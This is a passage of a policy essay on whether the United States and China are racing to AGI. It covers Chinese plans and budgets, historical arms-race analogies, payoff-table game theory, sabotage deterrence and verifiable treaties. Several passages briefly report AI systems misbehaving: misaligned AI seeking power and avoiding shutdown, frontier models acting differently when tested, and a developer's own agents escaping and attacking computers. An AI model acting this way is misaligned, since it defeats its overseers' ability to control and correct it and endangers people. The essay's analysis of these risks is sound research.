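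American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that around 2021 and 2022, American officials who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular, and especially about China reaching AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

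Companies found the story useful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That is far from true of AI investment as a whole, though it may have been true of some category of government spending. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in that year alone, which averages about nine times Alibaba's annual spending per company.

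The damage that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared is easiest to see in safety cooperation. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, that the international network of AI safety institutes had left out Chinese institutions. The United States had also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Talk of a race was probably not the only cause, since American officials also worry about China's military and domestic surveillance.

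### What Chinese plans and budgets show

Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim about China more closely in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 paper that became a chapter in a 2026 book. He looked at Chinese leaders' public statements, how much China invests, and whether it is concentrating its resources as a race to superintelligence would require. He concluded, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of such a race with China "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His objection concerns what China is doing now. He still considers it plausible, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

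Chinese official documents mostly support him:

| Date | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2017** | State Council, *New Generation AI Development Plan* | China should become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| **April 2023** | Summary of a Politburo meeting | Officials should value the development of "general AI" and guard against its risks |
| **August 2025** | State Council, *AI+* guidelines | More than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030 |
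| **March 2026** | 15th Five-Year Plan | The country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

The AI+ guidelines are the most detailed statement of China's national AI strategy, and Transformer notes that they do not mention AGI or superintelligence. Their numerical targets measure how widely people use AI. The Five-Year Plan does not commit anyone to a date or a method. The Chinese term translated as AGI also means something closer to "general-purpose AI", so an official who uses it may be thinking of a tool with many uses. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Technologies like these are not contests with a winner, although a country can lose a great deal by adopting them late.

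Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that real AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. A government that took this advice would invest in robots and factories as well as ever-larger language models. JPMorganChase similarly describes China's strategy as a bet on rapid adoption at home and exports of cheap, "good enough" models.

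Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign that China is concentrating resources in a large state project like the Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power. Without central control, a state-led attempt to build AGI by the American method would be very difficult, because advanced chips are scarce in China and its companies are competing for them.

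### The evidence that China is racing

Chinese company heads, like American ones, say they are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said repeatedly that AGI is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told investors in early 2025 that AGI was now the company's primary objective, and that September he named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Zhipu, another developer, also says it is pursuing AGI.

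Critics often discount talk of AGI from American executives who are raising money, so they should discount it from Chinese executives too, though executives with something to sell can also be sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies". That was already a little too strong in 2025, and Chinese developers have continued to compete since then.

Comparing budgets also doesn't settle the question, because a company might spend little either because it has modest aims or because it can't buy what it wants. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in private funding and its stock-market launch, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. In 2024 Liang told a Chinese interviewer that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for DeepSeek and that money never had been. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer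 that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital. Supporters of export controls could accept all of Ó hÉigeartaigh's figures and reply that the controls are keeping China from racing.

The government is trying to remove this constraint. In May 2024 it set up its third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Phones, cars and weapons also need chips, so the fund does not show that Beijing wants AGI. But an AGI programme could start much faster if the chip factories already existed.

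Beijing's caution about buying Nvidia chips is evidence that China is not racing to AGI. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and believed the first country to build it would dominate the world, would probably buy every good chip it could get. China has instead protected its own chip industry, which suggests that its leaders expect a long competition, although they might also fear that Washington could cut off supplies again at the worst time.

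Chinese models are also close behind American ones, by six to twelve months on Amodei's estimate. This is better evidence of China's ability than of its aims. Lawfare points out that AI knowledge leaks and that companies quickly copy it, including by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A country can therefore stay close to the leader while spending less. Still, the small gap makes it more plausible that China will race in future. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that if American laboratories reach superintelligence, Chinese ones will probably follow soon afterwards.

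Some scholars see a race in the same facts. Ferguson, in *AI and Global Security* (2026), calls the superpowers' contest a "barely controlled" race. Part of the disagreement is over what "race" means. If it means any intense contest for technological leadership, China is in one and has said so since 2017. If it means making decisions mainly to reach AGI first, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, the term fits some Chinese companies better than it fits their government.

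China could have a secret AGI programme. Public documents would not reveal one, and China has no free press to expose it. But a large programme would still leave traces, because it would have to take chips and engineers away from companies whose models anyone can download and test. The lack of visible evidence is therefore some evidence against a large programme, though it would be weaker if Chinese companies stopped publishing.

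### How a false belief could come true

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the idea of an AI arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The term has a precise meaning in sociology: a belief that is false at first but makes people act in ways that turn it into a fact. In the case of AGI, this would happen in six steps:

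1. American executives and officials say that China is racing to AGI.
2. Other officials come to believe it, partly because the people who know most about AI are the ones saying it.
3. Washington acts on the belief by restricting chips, funding its own developers and declaring that it must dominate.
4. Chinese leaders cannot see why Washington acted. They can see the restrictions and the declarations, and conclude that the United States expects AGI to give it lasting power over them.
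5. Beijing responds by making AGI a national priority and hiding some of the work.
6. Americans discover the Chinese programme and conclude that they were right from the start.

Political scientists would call steps 3 to 5 a security dilemma, in which one state's attempts to protect itself make another feel less safe. An official who sincerely fears China can start it as easily as a lobbyist who only pretends to.

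Steps 1 to 3 have largely happened, though the Trump administration talks more about market dominance than about AGI. Part of step 4 has probably happened too. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation each prompt more of the other. It warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in dangerous places such as the Taiwan Strait. But so far Beijing has mainly responded by trying to make its own chips and restricting exports of materials that others need. Step 5 requires something more specific than these responses to a trade and technology conflict.

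It can be hard to recognise step 5 from the outside. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is racing to AGI, and then learns that it is building several huge data centers. She would expect to see this with probability 0.9 if China were racing, and 0.6 if it only wanted more AI in its economy. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a race rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27 per cent.

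A colleague who started at 80 per cent would go to 86 per cent. Both have learned little, because China would have reason to build the data centers whether or not it was racing, but each can cite them in support of the view they already held. Suppose the first analyst learns instead that Beijing has moved most of the country's advanced chips into one closed programme. If the probability of that move is 0.5 when China is racing and 0.05 when it is not, her estimate rises from 20 to 71 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why it is better to look for actions that a country would rarely take unless it was racing.

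Showing that American talk had caused a Chinese race would require two kinds of evidence. The first is a change in Chinese behaviour, such as a national deadline for AGI, central control of computing power, or leading companies suddenly ceasing to release their models. The second is a link to what Americans said and did, ideally speeches, planning documents or later memoirs in which Chinese officials give it as their reason. Timing alone would be weak evidence, because each side can pick a starting date that makes the other the instigator. The Five-Year Plan mentions general AI and came eight months after the White House published *Winning the Race*, but the Politburo had already mentioned general AI in April 2023, before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project. Beijing's 2017 plan might look like the start of the race, but it came nine months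 after the Obama administration's own AI strategy and two months after a British-American program, AlphaGo, beat the world's best Go player in China.

Supporters of racing reply that China would race whatever Americans said. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post, describes this as their more common argument. Aschenbrenner argues that Beijing will mobilise once it understands what AGI can do, which it could learn from the technology itself. If American systems soon automate much of AI research, Chinese leaders are unlikely to need American rhetoric to see that it matters. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks more careful language would be enough to prevent a race. It is weaker as an argument for racing, because it implies that American progress would itself prompt China to race. Rendall and colleagues worry about the effects of both American progress and American rhetoric,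 and think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

Beijing's response would also depend on what it thought it could achieve by racing and whether it trusted Washington to hold back. Announcements that America will never slow down weaken that trust, even if they are meant only for voters at home.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by 1939 refugee physicists had good reason to fear a Nazi atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. Germany started a uranium project that year. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to a modest research effort that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States began its full-scale bomb project, the Manhattan Project, also in 1942.

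Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, an essay he published in 1985, he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In late 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He wrote that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see if the bomb would work, while others hoped that it would shorten the war with Japan or feared for their careers. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

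By then the project was helping to create a new rival, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He took the silence as a sign of secret weapons work and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies confirmed his suspicion. Stalin made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, helped by information stolen from Los Alamos. This is close to steps 4 and 5, except that the Americans had set out to beat Germany.

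The second case began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the missiles built in response, made the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs led American analysts to cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Later evidence suggested that only four were ready to use, while the United States already had dozens.

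The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in a 1967 speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. In a rare admission for an official, he also said that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. He had a political reason to stress this, since he was arguing against a costly missile defence. The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis. By about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

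Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying by technology companies with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in military spending exaggerated a foreign threat. The missile gap fits this description well, but the fear of a German bomb fits it poorly, because the physicists who raised the alarm had little to gain and were right to worry in 1939. Their example supports starting a defensive project under uncertainty, but it also shows how hard it is to stop one after the reason for it has gone.

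Both cases differ from AI in ways that matter:

- Germany was years from a bomb, and the Soviet Union had a handful of missiles. Chinese models are months behind American ones, and anyone can test them.
- A bomb has almost no use outside war. AI earns money and improves public services, so China would go on developing it even if nobody believed in a race.
- Satellites could count missile launchers, and Allied investigators could read captured German papers. A photograph of a data center doesn't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or training the next model. It may therefore take longer to correct a mistake about AGI.
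- Two governments ran the nuclear build-up. Private companies lead AI development in both countries, so even governments that agreed to stop racing would still have to restrain them.

Supporters of racing can use the first two differences to argue that this rival is real and near. The third is a reason to be more cautious about claims that China is racing and to find better ways to check them.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

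American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks then lapsed. In May 2026 Transformer cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official discussions, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

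The talks became official after Trump met Xi in September. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington said both sides had agreed to the name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Pakistan's Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). China's other documents likewise treat AI as a broad economic matter and barely mention superintelligence, though the different name may only reflect diplomatic caution.

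The two governments planned their next exchange for no later than November. A channel for incidents would be useful even if they agreed on little else. Without one, Beijing might mistake an escaped AI agent's attack on Chinese computers for an American operation. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer may need days to realise that its own agents are responsible for an attack. The dialogue could also let officials on each side learn about the other without relying on companies that have chips or models to sell. It would do more to interrupt the six steps if the two sides also exchanged facts that each could check, such as the size of their largest training runs.

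Both governments have kept competing in the meantime. Within days of the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and American restrictions on the most advanced chips remained in force.

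## Would winning the race serve the winner?

Some critics think a country that raced to AGI and won would probably regret it, even if China were racing too. They accept much of what supporters of racing believe, but argue that these beliefs are reasons for restraint. They have a good case against committing to race no matter what the rival does. Their case is weaker if the rival would race anyway, so its strength depends largely on whether one side's restraint would change the other side's plans.

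### One payoff table, revised three times

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and then change one outcome at a time. The table shows country A's payoffs in each version, and country B's payoffs mirror them.

| | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | A holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see it** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
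| **After counting the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **After doubting that the winner could dominate** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **After adding the gains from cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the dangers lowers both countries' payoffs from a race, but each still does better by racing, whatever the other does. Country A gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 by racing if country B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races.

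The two philosophers say that once the prize for racing alone falls to 3, racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other side does. This is true only in the narrow sense that A now gets 3 either way if B holds back. If B races, A still does better by racing. A should therefore race if it sees even a 1 per cent chance that B will race, provided its own choice has no effect on B.

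Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also need to claim that A's choice affects B. If A races, B may conclude that it must race too. If A holds back, it can still use diplomacy or threats to stop B.

Suppose B is certain to race if A does, so A gets 1 by racing. If A holds back and B races with probability q, A expects 3 × (1 − q), which is more than 1 if q is below two thirds. With the supporters' original payoffs, q would have to be below one third. Restraint can therefore make sense even on the supporters' own numbers, but only if it is very likely to influence the rival. The exact fractions mean little, because the two philosophers rely only on the order of the payoffs. B must also be able to see that A is holding back before it chooses.

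Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to mobilise anyway, which puts q close to 1 and makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that nobody can be certain a rival will race no matter what. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain.

The last row is the only one where A has a reason to hold back even if it can't influence B. If B holds back, A gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by racing, but if B races, A should still race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do so. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will hold back is more than one third.

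The rise from 3 to 5 represents the gains from working together, such as shared safety research, common rules and a lower risk of war. Two countries that merely refrained from racing would not get all of these gains. The last row is therefore a reason to seek an agreement, though anyone who thinks an agreement is impossible can reject that reason.

### Dangers that remain after the finish

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because they count five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

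- A misaligned AGI takes power from humans.
- Somebody uses an aligned AGI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to keep its rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes damage one part of society after another until it can't recover.
- People hand over more and more decisions to obedient AI systems, because those who refuse fall behind.

If each of the five dangers independently had a 5 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first. A country could win the race with a perfectly obedient AGI and still face the other four, because preventing them depends on laws, diplomacy and security that take time to build. Supporters of racing can reply that some of these dangers could arise without a race. For example, ordinary market competition could also lead people to hand decisions to AI. But a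 race would leave less time to respond.

The two philosophers also argue that racing makes safety research less useful. They borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI is no more capable than its safety methods can handle. Suppose those methods work up to level 9 and the developer is about to build a system at level 10. Tests that reveal the problem, audits that look for hidden goals, and forecasts of what the next model will be able to do help only if the developer can then stop. Methods for getting useful work out of an AI that may be untrustworthy also stop working above some level of capability.

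A developer in a race tries to avoid stopping, so it benefits less from safety research, and it also has less time to do that research. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing answer that AI systems will increasingly do safety research themselves, so more of it could fit into a shorter period. That may happen, but rivals would be tempted to use those systems to build more capable AI instead. Racing weakens restraint but does not remove it, since companies under competitive pressure still stopped for weeks during the pauses of 2026.

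Rendall and colleagues think losing control of AI is the worst danger, because everyone would share the loss. Designers may give an AI the wrong goal. Even when an AI behaves well in training, they may not know why. Frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes act differently. A misaligned superintelligence would have reasons to seek more resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

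In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent gave at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They were giving opinions about systems that did not exist. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none. Fearon asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine.

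### Can a country spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work is a good answer to the argument about stopping. A country a year ahead could stop for three months after a failed test and still be nine months ahead, without having to trust anyone. He thinks it could also set up an international safety regime once it was strong enough.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting the regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little concern about alignment in the Trump administration. The White House Accord is some evidence of concern, but it doesn't limit the speed of AI development.

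A leader would also need to know the size of its lead. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, which leaves wide room for error. A government that paused development for eight months when its rival was six months behind would lose its lead. A government that worried about this mistake would probably pause too briefly. If dominance requires a large lead, time spent on safety would also make dominance harder to reach, because the country couldn't use that time to pull further ahead.

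### How large a lead gives dominance?

Supporters of racing often assume that AI at some level of capability will dominate anything below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think progress may be more continuous. If so, a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that a country was unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Armies need many drones and other weapons, and factories take time to build them, especially if robots improve slowly.

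A large lead may also be hard to get and keep:

- **Diminishing returns:** each further gain may need much more data and computing power, while a follower can reach the same point more cheaply.
- **Imitation:** a competitor can catch up through distillation.
- **Theft:** state spies could copy a finished model.
- **Sabotage:** a country that expects to lose may attack the leader's data centers.

A stolen model is of limited use to a country that lacks the chips to run many copies of it or the engineers to improve it. China has the engineers but is short of chips, so supporters of export controls can argue that a lead in computing power would survive the theft of a model. Companies could also use AI to improve their security.

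Nuclear weapons are a separate obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that a country that fears a disarming attack can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker can't rehearse under real conditions and could lose several cities if it failed. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear peer. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because people trying to predict how a superintelligence would fight may be like gorillas trying to predict how humans would.

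The best reply to the argument from continuous progress is the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Suppose China is six months behind when American AI begins to speed up research tenfold. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States has made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. China is still six months behind, but the gap in capability may be very large. To use this advantage, the United States would still have to turn its research into weapons before China began its own acceleration or stole the results.

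Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This doesn't rule out a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion, because the AI itself might gain it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, develop this into a general argument against racing. Corin Katzke works at the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman at Oxford. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Such an advantage would probably require a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. But a sudden leap would also leave the least time to develop ways to control the system, and losing control would be most dangerous with a system that could defeat every army.

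A supporter of racing has to believe that progress will be fast enough to give the winner dominance, yet slow enough, or alignment easy enough, for the winner to keep control. Both could be true. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they give an example in which a rational government still goes ahead. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. If it holds back, it expects a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Going ahead lowers the chance of an outcome that bad from 20 to 10 per cent, so the government accepts a 10 per cent risk to human survival. If an agreement could reduce the chance of China building one to 5 per cent, the same government would hold back.

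### Would a rival attack before the finish?

Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to increase the risk of war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, that country has a reason to attack while the project is unfinished. It might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited. The two see three ways in which a country could race without much risk of this:

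- **Its rival doesn't understand what superintelligence would mean.** But then the rival isn't racing, and the main reason to race disappears.
- **It keeps the project secret.** This is unlikely to work, because others can observe its construction, energy use, supply chains and staff.
- **Its rival thinks it can win.** But then the race is close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

A rival that spied successfully might be calmer because it could keep up, but the leader would lose its advantage. Tighter security would protect that advantage but give the rival more reason to attack.

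A fourth possibility is that the rival understands the danger and still doesn't dare to attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues take this seriously because an attack might not destroy the programme, and because they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless work on computers. Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though it is harder to count on this now that the US government uses the word in the titles of its agreements.

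The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Taiwan makes the situation more dangerous, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to military force. This is weak evidence, since players in a war game don't suffer the consequences of using force.

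Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. Even if Fearon is right that nobody can carry out a disarming strike, a government may attack first if it thinks its rival's AI is about to make one possible.

War could also start without a deliberate decision to stop a project. Automated weapons leave commanders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that is losing ground in the race could be tempted to automate its nuclear launches. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system, known as the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack could disable a country's weapons without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a war expecting to win.

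Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, draws nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI, when states may misjudge what their rivals can do or intend to do. A faster and more open race, she argues, would shorten that period and give everybody a clearer view of the risks. AGI might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the same collection that competition is already leading companies to cut corners, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable.

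Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports speed. A shorter period of confusion is safer only if the confusion doesn't also get worse, and racers have good reasons to hide their work. Her case would be strongest if governments published reliable information about their progress while moving fast. Even then, a country that learned it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system, as Tan warns.

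### Who would win inside the winning country?

Many supporters of the race want the United States to win to protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that victory might destroy that democracy. If a superintelligence could defeat foreign armies, the few people who controlled it, whether company heads, project leaders or security officials, could also overpower the rest of the country. A coup would become much easier, since Aschenbrenner's point about dictators with robotic forces also applies to plotters at home.

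Governments could prepare for this by dividing control of an AI among several institutions, or by requiring it to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should. But a hurried, secret project would leave lawmakers and the public little chance to agree on such rules. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any rules could constrain so much power.

Supporters of racing can reply that a risk of tyranny at home is better than near-certain domination by a foreign dictatorship, which is reasonable if those are the only alternatives. The risk of tyranny at home is also a weaker argument against people who want to win only for national security, although even they should consider whose security a coup would protect.

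### When is it better to hold back?

A forum post that disputes this view, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, quotes a writer who says: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when this would be true. Their model has two countries, each of which chooses a careful pace or a fast one:

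- The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B, from using it later.
- If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls to x.
- If either country hurries, both pay a cost c for the extra danger.

Against a careful rival, hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x, where x is the chance that the rival still gets there first. If being first is worth A and being second is worth B, the country gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) on average by hurrying. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2.

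If c is less than 2, each country does better by hurrying, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 2, neither wants to hurry as long as the other is careful, so mutual care is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country whose rival is hurrying already bears c and still gains 2 by hurrying too. The danger cancels out of that country's choice for the same reason as in Tan's model.

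Much of the dispute about racing is over these numbers. Critics think c is very large. Supporters think coming second would be terrible, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country still benefits. If losing meant domination, with B at −10, the gain from hurrying would rise to 5, and mutual care would be stable only if c were more than 5.

The model also assumes that two racing countries create no more danger than one, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. Suppose c is 3 when one country races and 6 when both do. With the original prize, a country that joins a race then gains 2 and loses 3 from the added danger, so it should hold back even though its rival is racing. Someone who thinks a second racer adds a lot of danger can therefore reject racing without expecting any cooperation.

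Abraham and colleagues then have the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each earns something from ordinary AI along the way, and if one hurries, the other can punish it by hurrying from then on. Suppose the gain is still 2 and c is 1, so that a single choice would lead to a race. Suppose also that a year of mutual care is worth 1 to each country and a year of mutual racing is worth 0.5. A country that hurries alone gets 1.5 that year, and the other gets nothing. Their formula then implies that mutual care is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the coming year is below 50 per cent. Above that, the threat of later punishment is too weak to deter hurrying.

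These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. Restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer, just as the systems become most dangerous, so governments that want an agreement have a reason to negotiate early. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also concludes that countries may have reason to cooperate against the spread of AGI once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

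### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, proposed with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that countries should deter each other from building superintelligence, a plan they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under the plan, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no country would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centers.

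Unlike a treaty, the plan doesn't require anyone to trust a rival's promises, and sabotage would probably cost less than a race. Hendrycks and his co-authors share the critics' fear of racing. They compare racing to "global Russian roulette" because officials might accept a high risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

The idea of deterring superintelligence projects through sabotage borrows from nuclear deterrence, but AI is harder to target. There is no agreement on what counts as an attempt at superintelligence, whereas a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. Better algorithms and chips will also let developers train powerful models with fewer machines, perhaps spread over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to delay superintelligence at most.

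Its critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), also doubt that sabotage would succeed. Even in wars, states with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe and well-aimed damage. AI may also find and repair security flaws faster than attackers can use them. If cyberattacks stopped working, the threat would rest on missiles alone. One country might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden model there.

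Mueller's chapter describes three ways a country can keep others from attacking its AI projects: protecting the projects so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals or sharing benefits with them. Protection undermines MAIM, because a country that hides and fortifies its data centers takes away its rival's means of stopping it. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know who did it.

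Deterrence might make AI itself more dangerous. Each side would want systems that could police and outmanoeuvre the other, and training an AI to prevail over a powerful human opponent could encourage it to seek power. But countries might build such systems even without deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether sabotage or racing carries the higher risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence deserves further study, mainly because it could allow more time for safety research and diplomacy.

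### An agreement that each side can check

A verified agreement would remove the reason to race without threatening anyone's data centers. Katzke and Futerman think it is achievable because they see the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and the one it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the chance would have to be greater than one in two.

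Inspections could therefore help even if they missed some cheating. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and that inspections would catch a cheater 80 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating falls to about 17 per cent. In a trust dilemma, that may be enough reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma it would not be, because each side would rather race even if it were sure the other was holding back. In that case, inspections would have to lead to punishment, so a negotiator needs to know which dilemma the countries face.

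Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken a country's security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is used throughout the economy. AI has both problems, and they place it in an arms-control "dead zone" in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

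Katzke and Futerman think a treaty limited to superintelligence could avoid this. A superintelligence project would need the largest data centers, which satellites can detect, and no economy would yet depend on its product. Independent auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring features built into chips could reveal more. Countries could also protect military secrets by keeping their military AI out of inspected data centers.

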